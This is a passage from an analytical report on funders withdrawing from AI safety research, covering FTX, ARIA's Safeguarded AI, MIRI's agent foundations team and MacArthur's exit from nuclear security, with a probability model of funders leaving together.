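
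A possible clawback shortens a group's runway even if nobody asks for the money back. The $3 million research line in the earlier example had $1.5 million in reserves, enough for eight months after its main funder left. If $1 million of that came from a bankrupt funder and the group sets it aside for possible repayment, the remaining $500,000 lasts less than three months.

Some groups agreed to return FTX's money. The Alignment Research Center, which worked on the theory of alignment and was beginning to test models for dangerous abilities, said within weeks that it would return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. In 2023 Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The same year, FTX's lawyers went to court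 to get records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit that had received $6.5 million from FTX.

Other funders offered help quickly but on a smaller scale. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees that had lost money, and SFF pointed them to its faster Speculation Grants. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered bridging grants of less than $10,000, which might pay one researcher's rent for a few months but could not support a laboratory. But in the week of the collapse, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the areas it had shared with the Future Fund, because more applicants would now be competing for its money.

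One project survived in reduced form. In September 2022 the Future Fund announced a contest for essays that would change its views on AI, with prizes of up to $1.5 million each. The contest ended when the fund closed. Open Philanthropy ran a successor in 2023 with $225,000 in total prizes.

The best-known safety groups outlived the fund. The Alignment Research Center's testing team became a separate nonprofit, METR. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025, most of it as a matching pledge, and also supported the Center for AI Safety that year. These groups have strong reputations, however, so their survival is weak evidence of how individual researchers and new groups fared when their first grant never arrived.

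FTX's collapse also affected Good Ventures. Moskovitz wrote that he became fixated on the shortage of other funders afterward. Sharing the field with a second foundation had not protected his reputation, because outsiders took him for a follower of Bankman-Fried. FTX's failure therefore contributed to the discomfort that led Good Ventures to withdraw from some areas 19 months later.

### ARIA cancels the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI

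The Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, aimed to get useful work from powerful AI systems without having to trust them. Under its director, David Dalrymple, the plan was for people to first write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity network, and an exact statement of what must hold true in it. An AI system would then propose a way to run the network and supply a proof that its proposal satisfied the statement. If the proof passed a mechanical check, and the model and statement were right, people could rely on the proposal without understanding how the AI had found it.

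ARIA divided the programme into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. It planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part, which was to develop the AI that would use the tools. Applicants needed strong governance and security. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a first phase that paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

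ARIA ended the competition without choosing a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple says that shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that ARIA would probably reject every team. One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, asked whether they could stop at once. Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

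The reason was the speed of AI progress. When Dalrymple designed the programme, he assumed that a dedicated team would have to build the machine-learning abilities the plan needed. By late 2025 he expected that the leading companies' general models would soon have many of those abilities anyway. The last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, and METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete showed the same trend.

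Later experience gives his forecast some support. In a mid-2026 account of an alignment theory seminar, AFFINE (the Agent Foundations Field Network) says models are very good at well-specified problems with a clear way to check the answer, such as programming and technical mathematics. Writing proofs for a mechanical checker is a problem of this kind.

ARIA had also wanted a non-profit with strict governance to do the work, and a company's model does not provide that. This loss matters less because the programme's checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who produced it. But a team that uses a company's model depends on the company to keep offering it at a price the team can afford.

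If all five places in the first phase were filled, the teams spent 17.5 team-months on proposals that ARIA never judged. Finishing the competition would not have given them that time back, and if ARIA had then rejected everyone, they would have waited longer for the same result. Dalrymple's late change of mind hurt the applicants, but stopping immediately did them less harm than continuing would have.

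ARIA kept the rest of the programme and expanded its aims. The mathematical tools, originally meant for controlling physical systems such as power grids, would now also help people verify software and hardware and check the work of groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security, to protect the internet connections of water systems, power grids and air traffic control. He plans to release the tools openly so that AI companies can train their models on them, which would make the models better at using the tools and the tools more valuable.

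By December 2026 the programme had £59 million in funding and a rolling call for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks what they build. ARIA expects to fund only a few teams. It reserves the right to make no awards in a given quarter, pause the call or close it early, so applicants now know in advance that it may do what it did in 2025.

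Researchers who had hoped for the £18 million could apply to another public source, the Alignment Project, which ARIA also backed. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project's first round drew more than 800 applications and funded 60. Even if that round had used the project's full £27 million, the average grant would have been £450,000, so a typical grant could not have replaced the cancelled one. One recipient, the nonprofit LawZero, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The idea resembles Dalrymple's, but the components communicate in ordinary language, which is easier for people to read and much harder to check with certainty.

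### MIRI ends its agent foundations team

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, had spent most of its 24 years on technical research into how to make very powerful AI safe. Its agent foundations team worked on the most theoretical part of the problem, trying to define precisely, in mathematics where possible, what it means for something to have goals, make decisions and reason about itself.

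Abram Demski, a member of the team, studies tiling agents. He asks under what conditions an AI system that rewrites itself or builds a successor will preserve the properties that made the original safe. The successor may be more intelligent than its builder, so the builder can't predict what it will do in each situation. The builder has to trust it on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. A mathematical result would state when that trust is justified.

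In its newsletter of 14 June 2024, MIRI announced that the team would leave at the end of the month. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the senior figures who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results before AI became too powerful. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it become an independent group with its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal and financial administration, but decided against both.

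The public had about two weeks' notice, though the team knew earlier that its future was in doubt. Demski wrote that dealing with the decision took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, and that grant applications and job hunting then took more. His research slowed well before the money stopped, as it did in the laboratories that waited for the NIH.

MIRI was not short of money. Later in 2024 it projected that it would spend $5.6 million that year and end it with $16 million in reserves. It expected to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025, and at the higher figure the reserves would last about 2.3 years. If keeping the team had cost a hypothetical $1 million more a year, they would have lasted just over two years, and MIRI tries to hold at least two years of reserves. MIRI could probably have kept the team, but with little margin and with real doubt about whether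 its earlier donors would pay for its new strategy.

That strategy was to persuade governments and the public to halt the development of the most advanced AI. One reader of the announcement saw a contradiction in seeking a halt, which would give people time to solve problems, while dropping the slow theoretical research that needs that time. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research and might support more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it. The staff member still thought it good that the work existed. MIRI's leaders thought the research would probably come too late, not that it was worthless.

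Another reader at first thought the decision was a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the team, this reader concluded that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and set their own direction. Such an organisation was hard to find. The reader spent weeks helping the researchers arrange administration and advising them on how to form their own organisation, but the researchers had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda.

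After leaving, they became independent researchers. A little more than a month later, Demski still had no funding and had set up a page for monthly donations. He intended to continue the same research, partly because several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to. He also saw an advantage in leaving MIRI, where some of the work had been secret. He thought the secrecy had slowed that work by cutting researchers off from criticism, and he now planned to publish more and open some of his research calls to the public.

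The clearest sign of new money came from Tallinn. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, half through MIRI and half through Ashgro, a charity that receives money on behalf of many small projects. Sam Eisenstat, another of the institute's theorists, works on logical uncertainty, according to MIRI's *Sam Eisenstat*. He studies how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI no longer funded an agent foundations team, but it was still willing to handle a theorist's grant.

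The recommenders in that round included Soares, who had lost confidence in this kind of work the year before, and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive. Both belonged to the six-person group that recommended $251,000 of Eisenstat's total. SFF does not publish individual ratings, so either of them may have favoured or opposed the grant. SFF's process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so a grant can succeed even when other recommenders are sceptical.

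In the same round, SFF recommended two grants to AFFINE, totalling $244,000. In 2026, AFFINE held its first seminar, a month-long retreat for thirty people, with Demski among the mentors. The organisers wanted participants to think about the whole alignment problem and told them not to aim for anything they could finish in a month. Participants taught one another much of the material because there were too few experienced mentors. Asked a month afterwards how strongly they would recommend the seminar, they gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10. That score is not evidence that they will produce good research, and the organisers deliberately did not judge them on output.

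The seminar still helps the line survive by training newcomers, but money to employ them is less secure. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January and wants to add a longer fellowship, but it is still looking for money to pay its core team. All of the $837,000 that SFF recommended for AFFINE and Eisenstat in 2025 was Tallinn's money. This suggests that agent foundations, which used to depend on one institute's reserves, now depends heavily on one donor's yearly decisions.

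The other members' funding is harder to trace. SFF's published list of 2025 grants includes none in the name of Demski or Scott Garrabrant, the only member MIRI named when it announced the departure. Either may have received money through another group or from private donors.

### Four causes of exit

The table sets out the main cause of each exit and what had become of the work by late 2026.

| Who stopped paying | Main cause | Money involved | Warning | What became of the work |
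|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, 2024 | Preference | Under 5% of its yearly giving | Grantees heard before the public | Digital minds shrank, then became eligible again; Lightcone moved to other funders |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Insolvency | About $160 million committed | A few days | Well-known groups moved to other funders; the fate of many smaller projects is unknown |
| ARIA, 2025 | Changed strategy | £18 million planned | None before the competition stopped | The planned machine-learning work ended; related work on verified software grew |
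| MIRI, 2024 | Judgement of merit | Team's cost unpublished; $16 million in reserves | About two weeks in public, longer for the team | Moved to independent researchers and new groups, probably on a smaller scale |

The causes overlap. Moskovitz's low conviction about some subjects partly reflected his judgement of their merit, even though Good Ventures said it was not judging the grantees' work. MIRI grew more doubtful about agent foundations as it turned towards public campaigning. Dalrymple still believed in the aim of his programme but thought one part of the programme was no longer worth £18 million.

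The reason a funder left matters to anyone deciding whether to replace it. If the funder became insolvent, its exit is not evidence about the quality of the research, and a potential replacement can rely on whatever persuaded the first funder to pay. The same is largely true when a funder leaves because of its own preferences, though a new funder should ask whether it would mind the same things. Lightcone's work, for example, took up Moskovitz's attention and made him uncomfortable, but evidently didn't affect Tallinn that way.

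When a funder drops a research line because its strategy has changed, its reasons may apply to other funders too. If company models will supply the abilities that ARIA wanted, a second funder that put £18 million into the same work would also waste it. A judgement of merit by people who know the work well is stronger evidence against funding it. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored agent foundations for years, so they had good reason to hope it would succeed. But their verdict depended on a forecast of how soon AI would become dangerously powerful. A funder that expects more time, or thinks that AI systems will soon speed up theoretical research, could accept their assessment of the team's progress and still decide to fund the work.

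Only ARIA's planned work clearly ended, and it ended before the main phase began. The lines that already had committed researchers were harder to stop. Demski kept working on the same questions without a salary, and Rethink Priorities found some money for digital minds while Good Ventures was not funding that area. Both lines also had another possible source of support within about a year and a half, while overall AI safety funding was growing.

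## What happened when nuclear security lost its largest foundation

The lines of AI safety research lost their support while funding for the whole field was growing. Nuclear security was in a weaker position when the MacArthur Foundation decided to leave it. The field consists of think tanks, university centres and campaign groups that look for ways to prevent nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons. MacArthur estimated that it supplied about 45% of these groups' philanthropic funding. It announced its exit in February 2021 and made its last grants in 2022. It published its reason for leaving, and outside evaluators studied the programme before the decision and during the wind-down.

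### A bet on weapons material

By 2015, the MacArthur Foundation had given $460 million to nuclear security over three decades, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. That year it turned its nuclear grants into a "Big Bet", a programme with a limited life and a very ambitious goal. This one aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. MacArthur wanted the treaties and norms that restrain nuclear weapons to be more stable by 2025, and it wanted countries to negotiate an agreement on the materials by 2030.

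The consultancy ORS Impact evaluated the bet using data it collected up to June 2020. In *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) counted 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million, and found that the grantees had done well at the early steps. They had written credible policy proposals that reached senior officials, kept unofficial talks going between rival countries, and contributed to decisions in the United States, Japan and Finland, such as the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina.

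The United States had withdrawn from several agreements since 2015, and the treaties were considerably weaker than when the bet began. The evaluators called much of the grantees' work on the treaties palliative, meaning it slowed a decline without reversing it. They saw no clear "line of sight" from this work to the 2025 and 2030 goals.

The evaluators thought the 2025 goal might become achievable again if politics improved and MacArthur changed its strategy. They weren't sure whether progress had been slow because of the political climate or gaps in the strategy's logic, or whether their own data were too thin to show the grantees' influence. On its web page about the evaluation, the MacArthur Foundation warned that the evaluation was not an assessment of the wider nuclear field and that using it as one would be a misuse.

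### Why MacArthur left the whole field

MacArthur nevertheless left the wider field. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, explained that they saw no way to reach the bet's goals in the time available. In an earlier note, *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions*, they had praised the grantees' work and welcomed the election of Joe Biden, but doubted that a friendlier president would be enough to meet the timetable. This is a good reason to end the bet, but it doesn't explain why MacArthur didn't replace it with a nuclear programme with more modest goals.

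Some people in the field attribute MacArthur's withdrawal to changes inside the foundation. John Palfrey had become its president in 2019. Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run Ploughshares, a smaller nuclear funder, so the programme had lost its main advocate by the time of the review. Michael Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, wrote in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that the new leadership had grown tired of the subject and that grantmaking has changing fashions, as other fields do. He was hardly neutral, since MacArthur had helped to fund his institute and his latest book. He considered the bet a poor test because problems of this size need constant management and rarely go away. He also argued that people undervalue prevention because they measure success by what happens, and a nuclear war that never starts is easy to overlook.

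The foundation's practice of ending programmes supports part of his account. By 2019 MacArthur was winding down 13 areas of work, and all four of its Big Bets were due to end at some point. Palfrey defended the practice in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*, arguing that a foundation that never ends programmes cannot change with the times or take on new grantees. But the nuclear programme ended earlier than planned, so the review must have had some effect on the timing. Probably the evaluation gave MacArthur a reason to stop the bet, and leaders with other priorities chose not to replace it.

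The evaluators had judged one strategy against its own goals for 2025 and 2030. Another funder with different goals, such as keeping rival governments talking or training the next generation of experts, could have read the same report as a recommendation to fund the work.

### Three years of closing grants

MacArthur told its grantees by email in February 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear security, and then answered their questions in video calls. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told Inside Philanthropy that he hadn't expected the decision and doubted that anyone he knew in the field had. Grantees were grateful for the long notice. The foundation spent roughly $30 million on closing grants, which it called the capstone, and expected the last projects to finish in 2024.

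ORS Impact evaluated the capstone too. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws mainly on 62 interviews, about half of them with grantees. It rates each of the capstone's four parts on a scale of no progress, some progress, mixed progress and good progress.

| Aim | Money, $ million | Grantees | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | 5.5 | 13 | Mixed progress |
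| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | 4.3 | 5 | Some progress |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | 3.1 | 5 | Some progress |
| Support the field's core organisations | 12.8 | 10 | Good progress |

About $4 million more went to grants outside these four parts. The first round of closing grants included $2.6 million in final grants to groups from the earlier programme, according to MacArthur Foundation's *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field*.

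MacArthur's support for core organisations received the top rating, but the rating is weak evidence of how secure they were. The aim was to offer them flexible money, which MacArthur could achieve by paying it. All ten organisations tried to raise funds elsewhere, and nearly half found some replacement money. Most doubted they could carry on as before. A couple thought they or the whole field were in crisis, and a couple felt confident.

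Only ten organisations received this kind of support, whereas the Big Bet had funded 88. The other three parts took half the money and paid for newer work, which would also need another funder within two or three years. Researchers who wanted to challenge deterrence theory, which holds that the threat of retaliation keeps countries from attacking, had about two years. The evaluators considered this too short for much rigorous research. By mid-2024 the grantees had built a network of scholars and were still working on their studies.

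MacArthur was also paying to bring new people into the field while its own departure reduced the money available to employ them. Some people who came through the grantees' programmes found jobs in the field, and the grantees introduced 33 new policies on diversity and inclusion. But a few grantees reported that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

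Some groups found ways to make their last grants go further. Chang and colleagues mention one that used its grant to win matching money from an individual donor. Another proposed putting its final award into an endowment whose returns would permanently fund a nuclear policy fellowship. MacArthur's staff told the evaluators that a funder should plan the end of a programme from the start and be clear about it.

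### How large the gap was

Other estimates put MacArthur's share below 45%. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), Alexandra Toma used data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, which she had led, to estimate that private funders gave about $47 million a year for nuclear issues and that MacArthur gave about $15 million of it, or 32%. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts MacArthur's giving at about $20 million a year, which would be 43% of Toma's total.

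MacArthur's share of funding also depends on the year chosen. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, cites annual totals from a public database of peace and security grants of $83.7 million in 2018, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. An annual contribution of $15 million would be 18% of the 2018 total and 45% of the 2020 total. MacArthur may therefore have based its estimate on a year with low funding, or it may have counted a narrower set of groups.

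Toma expected the shortfall to be much smaller than MacArthur's budget. The closing grants would supply about $10 million a year until 2023, and Longview Philanthropy, which was just starting a nuclear programme, expected to give about $10 million a year. After 2023, Longview's giving would replace all but $5 million of MacArthur's $15 million a year. She listed Longview's future giving and the plans of the other large funders among her main uncertainties.

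Five months after her report, FTX collapsed. Its Future Fund was going to provide about $10 million a year for this work, according to *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Longview had already hired two specialists to choose the grants, but it had only about $500,000 to grant for nuclear weapons policy in 2023. Open Philanthropy did not fill the gap because it had raised its standard for grants and was concentrating on AI safety and biosecurity.

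If Longview's giving had stayed at the 2023 level, the gap by Toma's method would be $14.5 million a year, nearly three times her estimate. If MacArthur's giving is also taken as $20 million, the gap would rise to $19.5 million. Both figures are correct only if every other funder gave the same amount as before, which nobody has established.

### The field by 2026

Money for nuclear security remained scarce. In April 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York described itself as the largest private funder of nuclear work and said that support for policy research and young experts had dwindled (*New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). The next month, Persbo and Seyle's *Reclaiming Relevance* (2025) referred to a "funding crisis".

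Earlier exits by other foundations also contributed. The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994, according to a count cited by Persbo and Seyle. The Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations left in the following decade. The Hewlett Foundation started a nuclear programme in 2008 and made the programme's last grants in 2014 (ORS Impact, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative*, 2015). Many groups turned to governments for money after the earlier exits, but government funding also shrank.

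The main new source of funding is a consortium that Carnegie organised with Longview, the donor adviser Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. It started with up to $10.2 million for two years, or about $5 million a year. By Toma's figures, that is a third of what MacArthur gave, and some of it would probably have gone to nuclear work anyway. Members review applications together, but each decides for itself what to fund. Persbo and Seyle, who work for PAX sapiens, hope this arrangement will attract more donors.

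Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications for 12 grants totalling $5.44 million. Two of the winners, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Council on Strategic Risks, had also received closing grants from MacArthur. But the consortium's grants pay for particular projects, while many of MacArthur's had been general support that a group could spend on rent or salaries.

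The best-known organisations have survived. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, one of the ten core grantees, set its Doomsday Clock again in 2026, and Ploughshares asked for year-end gifts in November in *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026). Tierney said in 2024 that his centre was stable and would adjust.

The effect on the field's workforce is much less clear. Toma had predicted, with very high confidence, a massive and possibly irreversible loss of talent. The capstone evaluation found that newcomers were leaving, which supports the direction of her prediction, but it doesn't count departures. Even a count wouldn't show how many people left because of MacArthur's exit, since by 2026 the government was offering fewer openings too. In *The End of Arms Control?*, an opinion column published as the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired, vanden Heuvel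 (2026) wrote that the Trump administration had gutted the State Department's staff of nuclear diplomats.

### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety depends more on its largest grantmaker than nuclear security did on MacArthur. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to direct 54% of the funding it lists for 2026, whereas MacArthur's share was 32% to 45%. Carnegie, another of the largest nuclear funders, stayed after MacArthur left. The second-largest funder on Manifund's list, the OpenAI Foundation, is expected to give a quarter as much as Coefficient. If Coefficient left the whole field, the other funders might not be able to replace it even with three years' notice.

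Longview's first nuclear budget also shows the risk of relying on money that donors have only promised. Toma's calculation was reasonable in June 2022 but out of date by November. A group that loses its funder today would make the same mistake if it counted on the Anthropic founders' revocable pledges before the money was paid.

The survival of the famous nuclear organisations is a less useful guide to what would happen to AI safety groups. Many of those organisations are decades old, have several funders, or belong to universities and large think tanks that work on other subjects. Most AI safety groups are young, and a larger share of their staff are new to the field. In nuclear security, recent arrivals reportedly left first. But a young field has had less time to fill its senior posts with the same few people, a problem that the capstone evaluators found in nuclear security.

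Experts on nuclear weapons also depend on governments more than most AI safety researchers do. Only governments can sign a treaty or give up plutonium, so a hostile administration can both keep good work from having results and reduce the number of jobs. AI policy groups face a similar risk, but a technical researcher can offer a better way of testing models to a company or a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute, and may find a job at either.

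The biggest difference between the two fields is that foundations had been leaving nuclear security for most of four decades when MacArthur left, while Manifund expects AI safety funding to more than triple between 2025 and 2026. A good AI safety group that loses one funder therefore has a better chance of finding another than a nuclear security group had. This advantage is smaller for a line of research that the new donors don't care about, and it would disappear if the new donors left at the same time as the old ones.

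## Why several funders stop at the same time

Three funders protect a line of research better than one, but only if they make their decisions separately. If they all depend on the same fortune, adviser or forecast, a change in it can lead all three to stop funding the research.

### The arithmetic of joint exits

Suppose n funders support a research line, and each has a probability p of dropping it in a given year. With probability c they all follow one shared judgement, so they all stay or all leave. Otherwise each decides independently. The probability that every funder leaves is:

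P(all stop) = cp + (1 − c)pⁿ

The term cp is the chance that the funders make a shared decision to leave, and the other term is the chance that all n separately decide to leave. If p is 30% and there are three funders, the chance of losing them all is 2.7% when c is 0 and about 16%, six times as high, when c is 0.5. The table gives the chance for other values, with p still at 30%.

| Number of funders | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 |
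|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 11.1% | 14.3% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.4% | 9.5% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 15.1% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 3.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% |

Adding funders reduces the risk that they all decide separately to stop, but not the risk that they all stop because of a shared decision. At c = 0.5, the chance of losing every funder stays at or above 15% no matter how many there are, which is higher than the chance with two fully independent funders. With three funders, halving c to 0.25 lowers the chance to 9.5%.

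Under the same model, once a group has lost one funder, the chance that any given remaining funder also leaves is c + (1 − c)p. If p is 30% and c is 0.5, that chance is 65%, compared with 30% if the funders were independent.

Correlation leaves average funding unchanged because each funder still has a 30% chance of leaving, and it raises the chance that all three stay from 34% to 52%. But losing all three at once is much harder to survive than losing one. The earlier example of a research line that costs $3 million a year and has $1.5 million in reserves would last 18 months after losing one of three equal funders, but only six months after losing all three.

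In this model, c is also the correlation between any two funders' decisions. Both funders in any pair leave with probability cp + (1 − c)p². If their decisions were independent, that probability would be p², so the difference, cp(1 − p), is the covariance of their decisions. Dividing it by the variance of a single decision, p(1 − p), gives c.

No one has measured c for AI safety. That would require records of how several grantmakers decided on the same research lines, and grantmakers rarely publish their refusals. Even with good records, the correlation would be hard to interpret, because funders also agree when they correctly recognise weak work. Suppose half of all lines are strong and each funder drops them 10% of the time, while the other half are weak and each funder drops them 50% of the time. Even if the funders never spoke to one another, their decisions would have a correlation of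 0.19. Three such funders would all drop a strong line only 0.1% of the time and a weak one 12.5% of the time, which is roughly what a donor would want. Correlation is harmful when it comes from causes that have little to do with the quality of the work.

The model also simplifies the real field by giving every funder the same p and applying a shared judgement to all of them. In practice, two funders may share an adviser whom a third does not use.

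### Shared donors and shared advisers

Some grantmakers that look separate spend the same people's money. Lightcone Commons started with contributions from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. If Moskovitz stopped funding AI safety altogether, Coefficient Giving would lose most of its money, and at the same time SFF would lose 46% of the money for a round like its 2026 one. A group with grants from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons could therefore depend on one household for much of its income.

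Sharing a donor matters most when the donor runs short of money or comes to dislike a subject, and less when a grantmaker's staff lose confidence in a line of research. SFF's recommenders make their own choices, so Moskovitz's money could still reach a group through SFF after Coefficient had turned the group down.

Shared advisers have the opposite effect, because they can lead donors whose fortunes are unrelated to judge a project's merit the same way. Coefficient Giving's staff advise more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety and security, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Luke Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that the outside funders he and his colleagues advised remained independent and declined most of their recommendations. That is good evidence that these donors don't simply copy Coefficient when it favours a project. It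 is weaker evidence about projects that Coefficient doesn't recommend, since a donor who relies on an adviser to find opportunities may never hear of them. How often this happens is unknown.

Advisers can also make funders less likely to leave at the same time. Muehlhauser said that over the previous year his organisation had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently dropped. A critic replied that most projects Good Ventures would not fund probably found no other donor, but said they were unsure. Coefficient Giving notes that Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advise donors independently of it.

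The advisers who help donors plan their giving may become more influential as Anthropic's employees begin to give. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare. He said in the Associated Press story carried by KSL that he had met a couple of these employees, but thought his relationships with advisers might matter more.

### Refusals as evidence

A funder with little time may take another funder's refusal as a sign that a project is weak. Applicants sometimes encourage this. In a comment on *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, a post about choosing charities, one grantseeker disclosed that SFF had given their group a small, fast grant but no money from its main process. The grantseeker said this should make readers think less of the group's work, but also meant that an extra donation would matter more to it.

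Muehlhauser warns that outsiders can't infer Coefficient's reasons from a refusal alone. He says that it declines most of the opportunities it comes across and that most of the outside guesses he has seen were wrong. Coefficient often declines work it considers good, either because another funder would suit the work better or because its staff have other priorities that quarter.

A refusal is evidence against a project, though weak evidence, if funders turn down bad projects more often than good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 50% chance of being worth funding, and that a funder refuses 60% of worthwhile projects and 90% of the rest. One refusal lowers the chance to 40%, and three independent refusals lower it to 23%. But if the second and third funders just followed the first, their refusals add no information, and the chance should stay at 40%. A fourth funder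 who treats all three refusals as independent will be too pessimistic, and by refusing will make the project look even worse to a fifth.

The case of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, shows how hard it is to tell whether funders are copying each other or deciding separately. In 2024 several donors gave it six-figure sums after a half-hour call. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others turned it down, and it closed. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that none of them gave him a specific criticism, and that they instead said they had better options, that politics no longer seemed effective, or that third parties had told them the group was not a good use of money. Someone advising readers on whether to step in argued that major funders usually have private reasons for rejecting a prominent group,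 and that other donors should be wary.

Only third-party reports suggest that one opinion spread between funders, and Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the matter. He also suspected that donors had read too much into a co-founder's early departure, which each of them could have weighed separately. A former employee later put part of the blame on the group's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, and knew of no funder that had refused without a brief evaluation or more. SFF had supported the group more than once. The refusals came close together, but the public record doesn't show how many separate judgements led to them.

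### Shared fortunes and shared forecasts

Much of the money for AI safety comes from people and institutions that own shares in AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic. The Associated Press story in KSL reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and says the amount he gives depends on his net worth. The wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and of the donors expected from Anthropic also depends on the value of AI companies.

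FTX's grantees lost a funder within days when a single fortune disappeared. A slump in AI shares would shrink several fortunes at once, but it might not make any funder stop giving. If Anthropic's share price halved, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion, and 1% of that would be $560 million, more than Manifund counted for Coefficient in 2025. The danger is greater for funds with little money beyond their AI shares, and for groups that have already hired people because they expect a gift.

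Tallinn points out that his money is needed more if AI progresses faster, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well. On this view, the shared exposure is partly a hedge, because if progress slowed and the shares fell, the money would be needed less urgently. But shares can also fall for reasons that wouldn't make the models already in use any safer, such as the high borrowing costs and recent turmoil at Nvidia that the Associated Press mentions.

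Shared beliefs about AI timelines (how soon AI will become very powerful) could also lead funders to stop at the same time. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky alleged that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement had held badly reasoned views on timelines, and that these views controlled funding. He was asking others to correct him and did not present a study of grant decisions. The exits by MIRI and ARIA are better evidence that such beliefs can end support, because both rested partly on forecasts of AI progress. If many funders adopted the same forecast, they could drop the same slow lines of research without consulting one another. No study has tested how often this happens.

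### When one exit shrinks another grant

One funder's departure can also directly reduce another's grant, even if the second funder has not changed its mind. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. When such a group raises a dollar elsewhere, it can accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient uses this to persuade new donors that their gifts go further, but when a donor leaves, the same limit can reduce how much the group accepts from Good Ventures.

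Suppose a group costs $3 million a year to run and won't take more than half of its income from Good Ventures. It receives $1.5 million from Good Ventures and $1.5 million from other donors. If one of those donors withdraws $600,000, the others still give $900,000, and the limit reduces Good Ventures' grant to $900,000. The group has lost $1.2 million, twice what the departing donor gave. If the limit is a fraction s of total income and the main funder always pays up to that limit, the group loses 1/(1 − s) dollars for each dollar that other donors withdraw. That is $1.67 at a limit of 40% and $3 at a limit of two thirds.

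Coefficient documents the limits, but it is conjecture that they make losses worse in practice. The grantees in its account choose their own limits and can relax them in an emergency. A strict matching requirement set by a funder would cause more trouble, because the grantee can't waive it. Under SFF's matching pledge to Lightcone, for example, every dollar Lightcone failed to raise, up to the pledge's maximum, cost it $1.25.

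An exit can also put pressure on the funders that remain by sending them more applicants, as FTX's collapse did to Open Philanthropy.

### When sharing results leads everyone astray

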